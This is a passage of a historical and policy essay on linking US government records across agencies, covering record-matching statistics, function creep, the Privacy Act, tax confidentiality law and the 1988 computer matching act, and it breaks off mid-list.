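# Linking Government Records Across Agencies: How It Outgrew Its Purposes, and What That Suggests About AI and Concentrated Power

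## What it means to link records, and what a limit on it is for

Record linkage means deciding that entries in two or more files refer to the same person, and joining them. In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a list of about 1.28 million people whose addresses it wanted. The IRS searched its own records for the addresses people had given on their tax returns and sent 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

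Governments collect personal records for fairly narrow purposes, such as assessing tax, paying benefits or running health insurance. The US executive branch has collected data on nearly every American, including tax filings, travel histories, military enlistments and Medicare records, as Ortiz notes in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022). Computer matching is the automated comparison of two agencies' files to find people who appear in both, or whose details conflict. The legal term "matching program", from a US act of 1988, covers only the computer matching that the act regulates, mainly checks on benefit payments and comparisons of federal personnel records.

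In one such program, which dates from 2022, the Justice Department sends the IRS the names and Social Security numbers of people who owe the government money, and the IRS sends back their mailing addresses. ICE asked for almost the same exchange of data three years later, but for a different purpose and under a different legal authority. The Australian researcher Roger Clarke (1994) classed all computer matching as a technique of mass surveillance. He granted that it can save money but warned that it is prone to error.

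### How two files become one

Linking records is easiest when both files contain the same identifying number. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes an ideal identifier as one where each person has exactly one value and each value belongs to exactly one person. If two records agree on such a number, they refer to the same person. In practice, clerks mistype numbers and people borrow them, so agencies often ask for a name as well. The IRS found about 90% of the addresses it gave ICE by matching both a name and a taxpayer number.

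A country's files can also be joined without an identity number common to all of them. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) describes a simulated version of Allentown, Pennsylvania, built to test language models on criminal investigation. Its records are spread over fifteen sources, representing public agencies and private companies, with no personal identifier common to all of them. An investigator can still take a number plate from a camera, find the registration at the transportation department, and use the owner's Social Security number to find bank records. Each step needs only an identifier that two files share.

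Where no single identifier is good enough, the analyst weighs several weak ones. The standard method is a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It assigns two probabilities to each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. It falls below 1 because people marry, move house and make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. The ratio *m*/*u* measures how strongly agreement on that field favours a true match, and its base-2 logarithm expresses the same thing in bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds. With λ as the probability of a match before anyone looks at the fields, the total weight is

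M = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + Σ log₂(mᵢ / uᵢ)

and the probability of a true match is 2^M / (1 + 2^M).

Suppose an official has one person's details and searches a file of 10 million people that contains that person once. The figures below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Agreement in true pairs (*m*) | Agreement by chance (*u*) | Weight in bits | Probability of a true match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
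| Before any comparison | – | – | −23.25 | 1 in 10 million |
| First name agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.49 | about 1 in 111,000 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.97 | 1 in 20,000 | +14.24 | about 15% |
| Postcode agrees | 0.8 | 1 in 1,000 | +9.64 | about 99% |

A record that matches on first name and birth date has only about a 15% chance of belonging to the right person. Among 10 million strangers, about 100,000 share the first name, and about five of those also share the birth date. The right person's record agrees on both fields only 87% of the time. The official should therefore expect about five wrong matches for every 0.87 right ones. Requiring the postcode to match too removes nearly all the strangers.

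Fields that disagree lower the weight. If the right person has moved and the postcodes differ, the weight drops by 2.3 bits, and the probability of a match falls from 15% to about 3%.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent of one another, which Splink's guide lists as a key assumption. In practice they are not quite independent, because first names go in and out of fashion, so people born in the same year share them more often than the general rate suggests, and twins share a birth date and usually a postcode. Such overlaps make the true probability of a match lower than the sum implies.

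Somebody must then choose a cut-off. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes such a system in use across prisons, probation and the courts in the UK. The system treats pairs of records that score above a set threshold as belonging to the same person, and gives them the same new identifier whether they scored barely or far above the threshold.

### Why rare targets produce false hits

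A match can also go wrong when every record belongs to the right person. An income figure may be a year out of date, or two agencies may define a household differently. Such errors matter most when the people an agency is looking for are rare.

Suppose a benefit has 10 million recipients, of whom 10,000 are ineligible, and a match flags 95% of the ineligible and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It correctly flags 9,500 people and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 49,950, so only about 16% of the flags are right. False flags outnumber true ones despite the low error rate because 9.99 million of the recipients are eligible.

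If the same match is run on a program where 1 million of the 10 million people are ineligible, about 95% of the flags are correct. When it is used to find 100 dangerous people in that population, only about one flag in 500 is correct. An accuracy figure for a matching system therefore means little unless the reader also knows how common its targets are.

This is the practical reason for a duty to check. The 1988 act requires agencies to verify a matching program's results before they cut or deny a benefit, and to let the person contest them. In the first example, the agency has 59,450 flags to check. At half an hour each, that would take nearly 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of one caseworker's time, while the comparison itself might take a computer minutes. An agency under pressure to show savings therefore has a motive to skimp on checking.

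### Creep, purpose and power

Better arithmetic would not settle whether an agency should run the match at all. Most of the argument about that uses the term *function creep*, which means using data or a system for purposes beyond those it was set up for. The main scholarly treatment is *The concept of function creep* (2021) by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, who observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analysed it. Koops defines it more narrowly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". On this view, creep differs from innovation because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. Koops's concern is partly that this goes unacknowledged, so nobody holds the debate that such a large change calls for.

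Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this makes creep look like an exception. He argues that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed, and that whoever has power over a system decides what counts as its purpose. The objection applies well to government files, which outlast the officials who promised to use them narrowly. But it makes it harder to tell a harmless reuse from an alarming one, while Koops at least identifies what is missing in the alarming case. Neither account fits very well when a legislature debates a new use and orders it openly, which expands the purpose but is hardly imperceptible. The everyday definition does cover this case, which matters because Congress has repeatedly passed statutes that require agencies to match their data.

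*Capability creep* is growth in what a state can do with the records it holds, without a decision that it should be able to do more. The purpose and the law may both stay the same. According to slides on *Record Linkage* from Eustat, the Basque statistics office, matching by hand took 3,000 clerks six months, with a false-match rate of 5%. By 1990, with a computer making three-quarters of the matches, 200 clerks needed six weeks, and the false-match rate was 0.2%. This sixtyfold fall in labour increased *surveillance capacity*, which is how many people a state can identify, profile and follow up, at what cost and with what accuracy. Before such a change, scattered files have some protection because combining them is a nuisance. Lawyers call this practical obscurity. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) likewise treats new purposes, new technical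 possibilities and weakened safeguards as separate ways down a slippery slope.

The usual legal answer to function creep is *purpose limitation*. An agency that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one without consent or specific legal authority. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has such a rule, and its effect depends almost entirely on what counts as "incompatible". *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) reports that European data protection authorities look at how the new purpose relates to the old one, the setting in which the data were collected, what the person could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, the risks, and any safeguards. These questions are sensible, but an agency eager to reuse a file can usually answer them in its own favour. Kornweitz adds that the broad mandates of police and intelligence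 services let them override the principle on grounds of national security.

US statistical law is stricter. *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (2026) traces how an order in the 1990s and a statute in 2002 defined statistical purposes, and so restricted how agencies may use the data and who may see identifiable records. The aim is "functional separation", which keeps the production of statistics apart from administration and enforcement. The law therefore prohibits an official from using a census answer in an investigation, whereas a compatibility rule would let the official argue that the use was compatible.

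Separation between agencies can serve a similar purpose without being absolute. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese system for identifying AI agents in which one ministry knows who the people are and another body knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. They concede that a state able to compel both can combine what they know, but they see an advantage in dividing the knowledge between institutions because compulsion then leaves a procedural record in two places.

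So far, the limits discussed have protected taxpayers and benefit claimants. The danger to politics is different and does not require a large database. Rule's *Infinite Discretion* describes how J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until 1972, used the bureau's reach to compile scandalous personal information on the political class and made himself indispensable to six presidents. This worked because the records were accurate, so a duty to verify them would not have helped. The problem was one official's discretion over what to gather and when to mention it.

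That worry is an instance of *power concentration*, in which a small group gains control over a society while the people and institutions that could check it lose the means to do so. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by a careers-advice organisation, notes that large undertakings have needed large workforces, 130,000 people at the peak of the Manhattan Project. This has been a check on leaders, who have had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. The 3,000 clerks were a small check of the same kind, since any of them might have asked what the list was for. Besides protecting individuals from error and misuse, a limit on linkage can therefore require more than one office to consent before anyone can assemble a file on everyone.

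### When a limit has held

A limit held if it stopped or reversed a use that officials wanted. It eroded if officials or courts reinterpreted it, if lawmakers exempted the use or overrode the limit with a later law, or if a court enforced it only after the data had moved.

Reinterpretation can weaken a limit without changing the text of the law. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts disclosure between agencies, but the White House budget office read those restrictions in ways that allowed matching. In 1988 a House committee said it knew of no computer match that the act's disclosure limits had prevented, as Ortiz recounts. Enforcement can also come late, as it did for the tax addresses. When a federal judge blocked the sharing in November 2025, ICE already had the 47,289 records, Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters. The limit eroded for those addresses, but the order, which an appeals court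 upheld in September 2026, has barred further transfers under the same procedure.

The test counts late enforcement as erosion because, even if a court orders an agency to stop using data it received, the agency still has a copy, and compliance depends on the office that wanted the data. The test also counts a later law as erosion. This may seem harsh, especially since a legislature is entitled to change its mind, but the test measures how durable a limit is, not whether it is good. A durable rule that prevents an agency from finding people who are owed money would pass.

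The successes of a limit are also harder to find than its failures. When officials never ask for a file because they know the law forbids it, there is usually no lawsuit or inquiry. If nobody has tried to cross a limit, it is hard to tell whether it would hold.

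## 1965 to 1976: the rejected data center and the first legal limits

In April 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles asked the US government to set up a national data center. Twenty federal statistical agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what data existed. The center would gather the tapes and make them usable for scholars inside and outside government. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus 2013) traces the proposal through the papers of the White House budget office, which took up the idea but failed to get the center built.

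### A data center for research

The budget office's consultant, Edgar Dunn, reported in December 1965 that the worst fault of federal statistics was that nobody could relate one agency's files to another's. "Record association is the paramount need," Dunn wrote. The center's staff would therefore match records where a study required it. For example, a researcher who wants to learn whether a training program raises wages needs the training and earnings records of the same people, because separate totals from two agencies can't show whether the people who were trained earned more as a result. Whoever joins the files usually knows who those people are, though the researcher doesn't need to.

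Congress held its first hearings on the proposed data center in June and July 1966. Ruggles and Dunn testified, and the proposal's supporters could not explain how the center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings, accepted that they did not intend to build such a system. He was worried about function creep, or "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", as officials pressed to add more information. The writer Vance Packard told the same hearing that Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone greedy for power. In a sermon that September, Michael Hamilton, a canon at Washington Cathedral, said that a tyrant might gain control of the files and dismantle the safeguards, but he still wanted the country to go ahead cautiously.

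The supporters replied that a statistical system produces totals, while an intelligence system produces facts about individuals. Dunn thought there would be little temptation to turn the first into the second. Ruggles added that central custody might protect people better where agencies were already abusing their files. Carl Kaysen, who chaired a third study of the proposal, judged the risks too unlikely to outweigh the gain in understanding the economy. These were reasonable arguments, but releasing only totals would not have answered the critics' worry about the records the center would hold. The supporters also had no safeguards to show. Kaysen's report left Congress to write a confidentiality law, and the budget office's head of statistics admitted that he did not know how to build privacy protection into the computers or the bill. Dunn later called the neglect of privacy in the 1965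 report "a gigantic oversight".

In February 1967 the budget director conceded that the center would hold only statistical summaries and samples. This was a real limit, because a sample supports a good deal of research without creating a file on everyone, but it came too late. The Joint Economic Committee was the only congressional committee to support a center. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee urged the government to wait until it had explored the technical requirements for protecting privacy. The budget office drafted a bill that nobody introduced, and by 1970 it had stopped work on the plan.

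The critics stopped a use that officials wanted, so this limit held. But they stopped only a building and an organization, and no law prevented the agencies from exchanging tapes. The Census Bureau had already used income tax returns for its 1954 business census, and it continued to match its records with those of other agencies. *Look* magazine pointed out in 1968 that agencies able to match one another's data effectively had a data center. The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* similarly argues that Congress concentrated on centralized collection by the state and paid too little attention to dangers elsewhere.

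### One number for many files

If separate files identify people by the same number, agencies can link them and do much of what a data center would allow. The Social Security number began in 1936 to record workers' earnings. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it for any new system of permanent account numbers, but they were slow to comply until they bought computers. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the Social Security Administration, dates the later steps. The Civil Service Commission adopted the number for federal employees in 1961, the IRS for tax reporting in 1962, the Veterans Administration for hospital records in 1966 and the Defense Department for military identification in 1969. Congress required banks to collect it from their customers in 1970.

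Each agency had a routine administrative reason for its choice. Together, these choices made linkage much easier, because each new file with the number could be joined to every earlier one. Five such files make ten possible pairs, and ten files make 45. Apart from the 1943 order, nobody had decided that the government should have a common key, which makes this a good example of capability creep.

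The Social Security number was also a flawed key for linking records. Until 1971 the agency took applicants at their word when it issued numbers, and by 2007 it had found more than 4.7 million people with more than one. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer printed a secretary's real number on a sample card for its wallets, and five years later 5,755 people were using it.

### The principles of 1973

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which then ran Social Security, asked an outside committee to study the problem in 1972. Most of its members probably felt no great urgency at first. They heard more than 100 witnesses and came round. Their report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

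- No organization may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organization uses it.
- People must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct a record about themselves.
- Organizations must make sure that their data are reliable for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

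The third principle is a strong form of purpose limitation because it lets the person decide whether their information can be used for a new purpose, however similar that purpose is to the old one. The committee wanted the code to bind private companies as well as government. It also wanted courts to be able to halt violations and award liquidated damages, a fixed sum that a victim can collect without proving a loss.

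The committee thought the danger of linking records would be small once strong safeguards protected the files, but that until then there was "a strong case to be made for discouraging linkage". It opposed a universal identifier and recommended that people have a legal right to withhold their Social Security number unless a federal statute required them to disclose it.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

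Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate. The act follows the committee's principles fairly closely on access, correction and secrecy, but departs from them on consent and enforcement. It covers federal executive agencies but excludes Congress and nearly all private businesses. The *Privacy Act of 1974* defines an "individual" as a US citizen or permanent resident, so visitors, students on visas and people in the country illegally have no rights under it. It applies only to a "system of records", meaning a group of files from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or number.

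The central rule bars agencies from disclosing such a record to any person or other agency without the individual's written consent. The Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* lists twelve exceptions. Some are narrow, such as disclosures to the Census Bureau and the National Archives, but two are broad enough to allow many kinds of disclosure.

The need-to-know exception lets an agency's employees see a record it holds if they need it to do their jobs. This is mostly an internal convenience, but a whole cabinet department can count as one agency, and the act sets no standard for how pressing the need must be. The officials who decide who counts as an employee and what each employee's duties are therefore largely control access to the records.

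The routine-use exception lets an agency send records elsewhere for a purpose "compatible" with the one for which it collected them. The agency must publish the new use in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and allow 30 days for comment, but it does not need anyone's approval. Suppose a housing agency wants another department's payroll file to check its tenants' incomes. The 1973 principles would have required the employees' consent, but the act allows the department to send the file after announcing that checking housing benefits is a routine use and considering the comments. Agencies began using the exception this way for computer matching in 1977.

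Agencies must describe every system of records in the *Federal Register*, including the kinds of people it covers and its routine uses. The form that collects the data must also tell people the authority for the request, its purpose, and what happens if they refuse. Few people read the *Federal Register*, but lawyers and journalists do, and if an agency shares data without a proper notice, they have a specific violation to challenge.

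The Privacy Act's remedies are its weakest part. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a guide from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the compromises between the House and the Senate. The act created a privacy commission that could study and recommend but not enforce. To win damages for an unlawful disclosure, a person must show that the agency's violation was "intentional or willful", so carelessness is not enough. Successful plaintiffs were to receive at least $1,000, but in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) the Supreme Court held that only people who prove actual damages qualify for that minimum.

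Investigators later compared the records of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security files and discovered that one pilot, Stanmore Cooper, had HIV. Cooper sued, and a trial court found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act. But in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court ruled that "actual damages" under the act do not include mental or emotional distress, which was all he had claimed. Most people whose records an agency wrongly shares cannot show that they lost money, and many never learn that their records were shared. The act lets courts order an agency to correct a record or show it to its subject, but it does not let them order the agency to stop sharing records. Plaintiffs who want such an order must rely on other laws.

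Congress took only part of the committee's advice on the Social Security number too. Section 7 of the act bars government agencies from denying people a legal right or benefit because they withhold the number. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number* describes this as providing "some limits", but the section exempts any demand that a federal statute requires and many systems already in use. In 1976 the Tax Reform Act, which closed the tax files to most of the government, also authorized the states to require the number for taxes, benefits and driver's licenses.

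### Tax files before and after Watergate

For most of the twentieth century, under a formula dating from 1910, tax returns were "public records" that people could inspect only on the president's order. According to a Treasury Department history of tax confidentiality, presidents used this power mainly to open the files to other agencies, and by the 1960s returns had become "a generalized governmental asset". The history describes this as unsurprising, since a president had little reason to refuse an agency that wanted more information.

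In 1973 Nixon authorized the Agriculture Department to inspect the tax returns of all farmers "for statistical purposes". Justice Department officials testified that the orders were prototypes for opening other returns to other agencies. After hostile House hearings, Nixon revoked them in March 1974. Meanwhile, Senate Watergate investigators learned that the White House counsel, John Dean, had sought political information from the IRS about people on a list of enemies, and that White House staff commonly asked for tax information and got it. One article of impeachment accused Nixon of trying to obtain confidential tax data for purposes the law did not authorize.

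The IRS had also been choosing political targets. From 1969 its Special Service Staff gathered information on about 8,000 people and 3,000 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Conservative Book Club and some 50 branches of the National Urban League. An internal memorandum listed attending rock festivals among the activities of interest. Commissioner Donald Alexander abolished the unit in August 1973, after learning that the memorandum came from the agency's national office. At a hearing published in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), Senator Frank Church said that other intelligence services had used the IRS as a "lending library" and that the FBI had misused tax information to disrupt political activists. Neither these activities nor Hoover's files at the FBI required a national data center.

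When Congress rewrote the rules on disclosing tax returns in 1976, the sharpest disagreement was over prosecutors' access to returns in ordinary criminal cases. Senator Russell Long wanted them to have fairly free access, on the ground that "It is all one Government." Senator Lowell Weicker's side answered that people prepare their returns for the IRS and nobody else. Congress also worried that people would report less honestly if they expected their returns to be shared.

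The new section 6103 of the tax code makes returns and "return information" confidential "except as authorized by this title". The title is the tax code itself, so an official who wants a file must find permission there, and a general power to investigate or share data may not be enough. Thirteen subsections list the permitted disclosures to recipients such as state tax officials, congressional committees, statistical agencies and, under conditions, federal criminal investigators. An agency that receives tax data must keep records of how it uses them, restrict access, and return or destroy the data when it has finished. The IRS can stop giving data to an agency that fails to do so. Oddly, given the history, these safeguards do not apply to tax information that goes to the president and the White House.

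Congress also made willful unauthorized disclosure, previously a misdemeanor carrying up to a year in prison, a felony with a maximum of five years. Federal employees convicted of it must lose their jobs. Taxpayers gained a right to damages of at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, because Congress recognized that the harm is hard to measure in money.

### A general rule and a specific ban

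| | Privacy Act of 1974 | Section 6103 after 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Most federal files retrieved by name or number | Tax returns and related information |
| People protected | Citizens and permanent residents | All taxpayers, whatever their immigration status |
| Who can add an exception | The agency, by publishing a routine use | Congress, by changing the law |
| Fault needed for damages | Intentional or willful violation | Negligence is enough |
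| Minimum damages | $1,000, after proof of actual damages | $1,000 per disclosure, without that proof |
| Willful unlawful disclosure | Misdemeanor | Felony |

The Privacy Act had to cover thousands of dissimilar files, from payrolls to medical records. Congress could hardly have listed every legitimate use of each, so the act needed some flexibility. But Congress did not have to let the agency that wanted to share the data also judge whether the new purpose was compatible with the original one. This makes reinterpretation the easiest way around the act, since an agency can widen an exception without a vote.

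Section 6103 requires officials who want a new use to go to Congress, where opponents can hear about it. It also gives the employee who handles a request a personal reason to refuse an improper one, which a damages claim against the agency does not. But it makes some useful disclosures slow or impossible. GAO's *Disclosure and Summons Provisions of 1976 Tax Reform Act* (1979), a review by Congress's auditors, found that taxpayers had gained confidentiality and that the effect on criminal investigations was unclear. GAO's *Effects of the 1976 Tax Reform Act Disclosure Provisions on Law Enforcement* (1981) supported changes to help law enforcement.

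Congress can still add to a closed list, and it has amended this one many times. Officials can also stretch an existing entry. The dispute over the addresses that the IRS gave ICE was about one such entry, section 6103(i)(2), which concerns criminal investigations unrelated to tax. But because the entry sets out who may ask and for what, a court could check the request against specific words.

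## 1977 to 1988: computer matching spreads and Congress regulates it

In 1977 HEW launched Project Match to find federal employees who were drawing welfare illegally. Other agencies had to decide whether the Privacy Act let them give HEW their payroll records. According to Clarke, the project compared the payroll records of about 3 million federal employees with records on roughly 78% of all recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families. Earlier matches were far smaller. A few states had been checking welfare rolls against wage records since the early 1970s, and in 1976 the FBI compared government payrolls around Chicago with welfare files.

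### Project Match

HEW first tried the method on its own 6,000 employees in Washington. *Time* reported that the pilot produced 216 raw hits, or names on both lists. Of these people, 77 were not eligible for welfare and another 39 were receiving too much. A raw hit proved little by itself, because a federal employee could be entitled to benefits. The first full match, in the District of Columbia, produced more than 1,700 raw hits, and Jacobson (1977) warned the government's personnel directors in a memorandum, *Project Match*, that many of these employees would turn out to be entitled to the money.

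The national results shrank at every stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of raw hits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hits | 33,000 | 100% |
| Left after filtering | 7,100 | 21.5% |
| Cases HEW investigated | 638 | 1.9% |
| Prosecutions | 55 | 0.17% |
| Convictions | about 35 | 0.11% |

Clarke (1995), in *Computer Matching by Government Agencies*, gives these figures and adds that nobody went to prison and the fines totalled less than $10,000. He calls all the offences minor, but also cites a civil-liberties group that looked at 15 of the cases and found six felony convictions.

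Judging the match by convictions is harsh, since HEW could stop an overpayment without prosecuting anyone. In the pilot, just over half the raw hits were wrong payments of some kind, but the national figures are not enough to tell whether that rate held nationwide. By March 1978 the match had produced more information than officials could properly check, according to *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology.

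The project also needed files from the Civil Service Commission and the Defense Department, which did not want to release them. The commission's general counsel objected that it had not collected its data on employees "with a view toward detecting welfare abuses", and doubted that there was enough reason to suspect any particular employee. Both agencies gave way. The commission reasoned that HEW could have obtained the data under the Freedom of Information Act anyway, and the Defense Department published a new routine use.

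When federal personnel officials asked whether to notify the employees, the Justice Department advised against it because it considered Project Match a law-enforcement program. Opponents, including John Shattuck of the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that calling the project law enforcement was hardly consistent with calling it a routine use. The White House budget office, by then the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defended the project to a congressman in late 1977 but conceded that whether two purposes are compatible "is ultimately largely a matter of judgment".

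### The guidance of 1979 and 1982

The Privacy Act made OMB responsible for overseeing how agencies applied it, so OMB wrote the rules for later matches. Its guidance of March 1979 let agencies disclose files for matching as a routine use. An agency was to run a match only if the financial benefit clearly outweighed both the cost and any harm to individuals. It had to consider alternatives, tell OMB and both houses of Congress 60 days ahead, and publish any new routine use for comment. It also had to return or destroy the records within six months unless the match was continuing.

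These conditions had little effect. The Office of Technology Assessment found that agencies estimated costs and benefits hastily when OMB asked for them. Almost nobody commented on the notices. OMB never disapproved a match, and its guidance did not make clear whether it could.

In 1981 President Reagan set up the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency to reduce fraud and waste. OMB's deputy director chaired it, and it gave the inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own agencies, a direct link to the president. The council promoted matching vigorously, and one of its matching project's first jobs was to revise the guidance. The new version, issued in May 1982, no longer required a cost-benefit analysis or advance notice to Congress, and it exempted matches within a single agency. Clarke attributes the change partly to agencies' complaints that the analyses were expensive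 and that measurable benefits often could not justify a match, though the second complaint was at least as good a reason to doubt the matches as to drop the analysis.

OMB later added a checklist and a ten-step model procedure, but agencies did not have to follow the model. They still had to publish routine uses, but even that requirement lapsed when an agency decided that an existing routine use already covered the match. Agencies weakened the limit on new uses of records by reinterpreting which uses were compatible with a file's original purpose. The purpose of a payroll file is to pay people, and if finding welfare fraud is compatible with that, it is hard to think of an administrative purpose that isn't.

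### Congress starts to require matching

Congress meanwhile ordered matches of its own. Starting in 1979, it required states to check AFDC recipients against wage data. In 1981 it required every member of a household on food stamps to have a Social Security number, which made duplicate claims easier to find. The Debt Collection Act of 1982 let agencies screen applicants for federal credit against IRS files and pass details of delinquent debtors to credit bureaus.

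The most far-reaching of these laws, the Deficit Reduction Act of 1984, required states to run an income and eligibility verification system covering AFDC, Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment compensation. Applicants had to supply their Social Security numbers, employers had to report wages every quarter, and state agencies had to exchange data with one another and with the federal government. By 1986 at least four-fifths of the states were matching records, most of them in response to federal directives.

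The 1984 act also opened the tax files further. The Social Security Administration had wanted IRS data to check the income and assets of people on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Section 6103 contained no exception for this, so the agency had recipients sign consent forms. In *Tierney v. Schweiker* (1983), a federal appeals court held the signatures invalid because the agency had coerced recipients into signing. Judge Abner Mikva observed that Congress had spoken "with two separate minds", telling Social Security to gather all the information it could and the IRS to keep tax information confidential. The 1984 act added an exception that required the IRS to disclose people's unearned income, such as interest, to Social Security and state welfare agencies for checking benefits.

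Supporting computer matching carried little political risk. In a 1979 survey, 87% of respondents thought the government was justified in using computers to check welfare rolls against employment records. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that Congress had considered privacy only minimally when it debated the 1982 and 1984 laws. States worried more about the workload. GAO's *S. 2756, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1986* (1986) reported that most states would delay developing their new systems by at least nine months while they altered old ones to meet the deadline. In 1987, 67% of states told GAO that a system for using federal tax data would probably cost more than it saved.

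The 1984 act included protections for the people whose records were matched. An agency could not cut a person's benefit until it had independently verified the information, and it had to tell the person what it had found and allow a challenge. In 1988, Congress extended both rules to many other matches.

### The 1986 study

By then Congress did not know how much matching was going on, so a Senate committee and a House subcommittee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to find out. The office requested data from the cabinet departments and 20 independent agencies. More than 140 agency components replied, and 37 reported taking part in matching.

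Eleven departments and four independent agencies ran 110 matching programs between 1980 and April 1985. A program could include many matches, because an agency might repeat a comparison every month or run it against several files. The study gives the total as 553 matches in one place and about 700 in another. The annual number of matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. OMB, which was supposed to supervise matching, received only 56 reports of matching programs from 1979 to 1984. Part of the gap exists because OMB's rules did not count matches within an agency.

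Agencies could give record counts for only 20% of the matches. Those matches alone involved more than 2 billion separate records. Agencies compared some of them repeatedly, so the total, counting repeats, was over 7 billion.

The share of hits that agencies found to be correct varied widely. The Commerce Department compared 22,000 records to find employees collecting unemployment benefits, got 98 hits and confirmed about 10% of them. The Veterans Administration compared about 15 million records, got 5,166 hits and confirmed about 23%. The Education Department looked for federal employees behind on their student loans and said all 46,860 of its hits were correct. That match was probably easier because it only had to establish whether a loan was overdue, whereas eligibility for a benefit depends on household, income and timing.

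Only three of the 37 components had analyzed costs and benefits before matching, and four had done so afterwards. The best evidence in favor of matching came from David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf, who studied four local systems that compared welfare rolls with wages. Benefits exceeded costs in all four, by 19% to 167%. The two researchers had chosen systems that worked well, with good data and staff to follow up hits, and they cautioned that wage matching might fail without those conditions. Matching also addressed a fairly small part of HEW's losses. The department's inspector general had estimated them at $5.5 billion to $6.5 billion in 1978, and fraud by recipients accounted for about 3%.

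The study's main conclusion was that new technology had "eroded the protections" of the 1974 act. The act relied on people to monitor their own records. That made some sense when an agency pulled one file at a time, but by the 1980s agencies were exchanging whole systems of records, and a person would have had to read the *Federal Register* to find out. The study warned that matching, networks and the Social Security number were together creating a "de facto national database", much as *Look* had suggested in 1968.

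Technology made matching cheap, but OMB and Congress loosened the legal limits on it. In 1988 a House committee knew of no match that the Privacy Act had stopped, and Ortiz relates that the committee also pointed to OMB's reading of the disclosure rules.

### What the 1988 act requires

Two worries led Congress to the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. Agencies had too little oversight, and people could lose benefits because of inaccurate data. A 1982 match in Massachusetts had become the standard example of the second. The state compared its welfare rolls with bank records, found about 600 people whose accounts seemed too large, and sent termination notices to about 160. More than 110 of those notices rested on errors. Some came from wrong Social Security numbers, others from money held in trust for a burial. (Accounts of the case differ, and some put the number of notices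 at 1,600.)

Suppose a state welfare agency wants to compare its recipients with a federal payroll file. The act takes the two agencies through these steps.

They must first sign a written agreement. It states the purpose and legal authority of the match, the expected savings, the data they will compare, what they know about the data's accuracy, and how they will secure and eventually destroy the records. The agreement goes to one committee in each house of Congress and cannot take effect until 30 days later. Anyone may ask for a copy. Because a state is involved, the federal agency must also publish a notice in the *Federal Register* 30 days before the match begins.

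The federal agency's *Data Integrity Board* then decides whether to approve the agreement. The head of the agency selects senior officials for the board, which also includes the inspector general, who may not chair it. If the board refuses, either agency can appeal to the director of OMB, who may approve the match after finding it lawful, probably cost-effective and in the public interest. The act provides no appeal against an approval.

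Before approving a matching agreement, the board must have a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to pay for itself. The board can waive this requirement in writing, and a match that a statute specifically requires does not need an analysis until its agreement comes up for approval again. This second exception was large, because Congress had by then required many matches.

People must receive *notice* when they apply for a benefit, and periodically afterwards, that the government may check their information by matching. This rule does not require the agency to tell them when it runs a particular match.

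If the match suggests that a recipient has a federal salary, the welfare agency cannot cut the benefit until an employee has *independently verified* the amount, whether the person actually had access to the money, and when they had it. Checking access would have identified the burial accounts, and checking the dates deals with out-of-date records.

The agency must then send the person its findings and let the person contest them. It must wait 30 days before acting on them, or longer if the benefit program's rules say so, unless public health or safety is at risk. A federal agency that has reason to believe its partner is skipping these steps must stop sending it records.

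Finally, the agreement is limited to 18 months. The board can extend it once, for up to a year, without a new review if the match has not changed and both sides certify that they have complied.

### What the act leaves out

The act defines a matching program by its purpose. It covers computerized comparisons that check eligibility for federal benefit programs or recover money owed under them, and comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records. It would not cover comparing driver's licenses with draft registrations to find men who failed to register, or a repeat of the Massachusetts match, which used only state and bank files.

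Even within that definition, the original act exempted:

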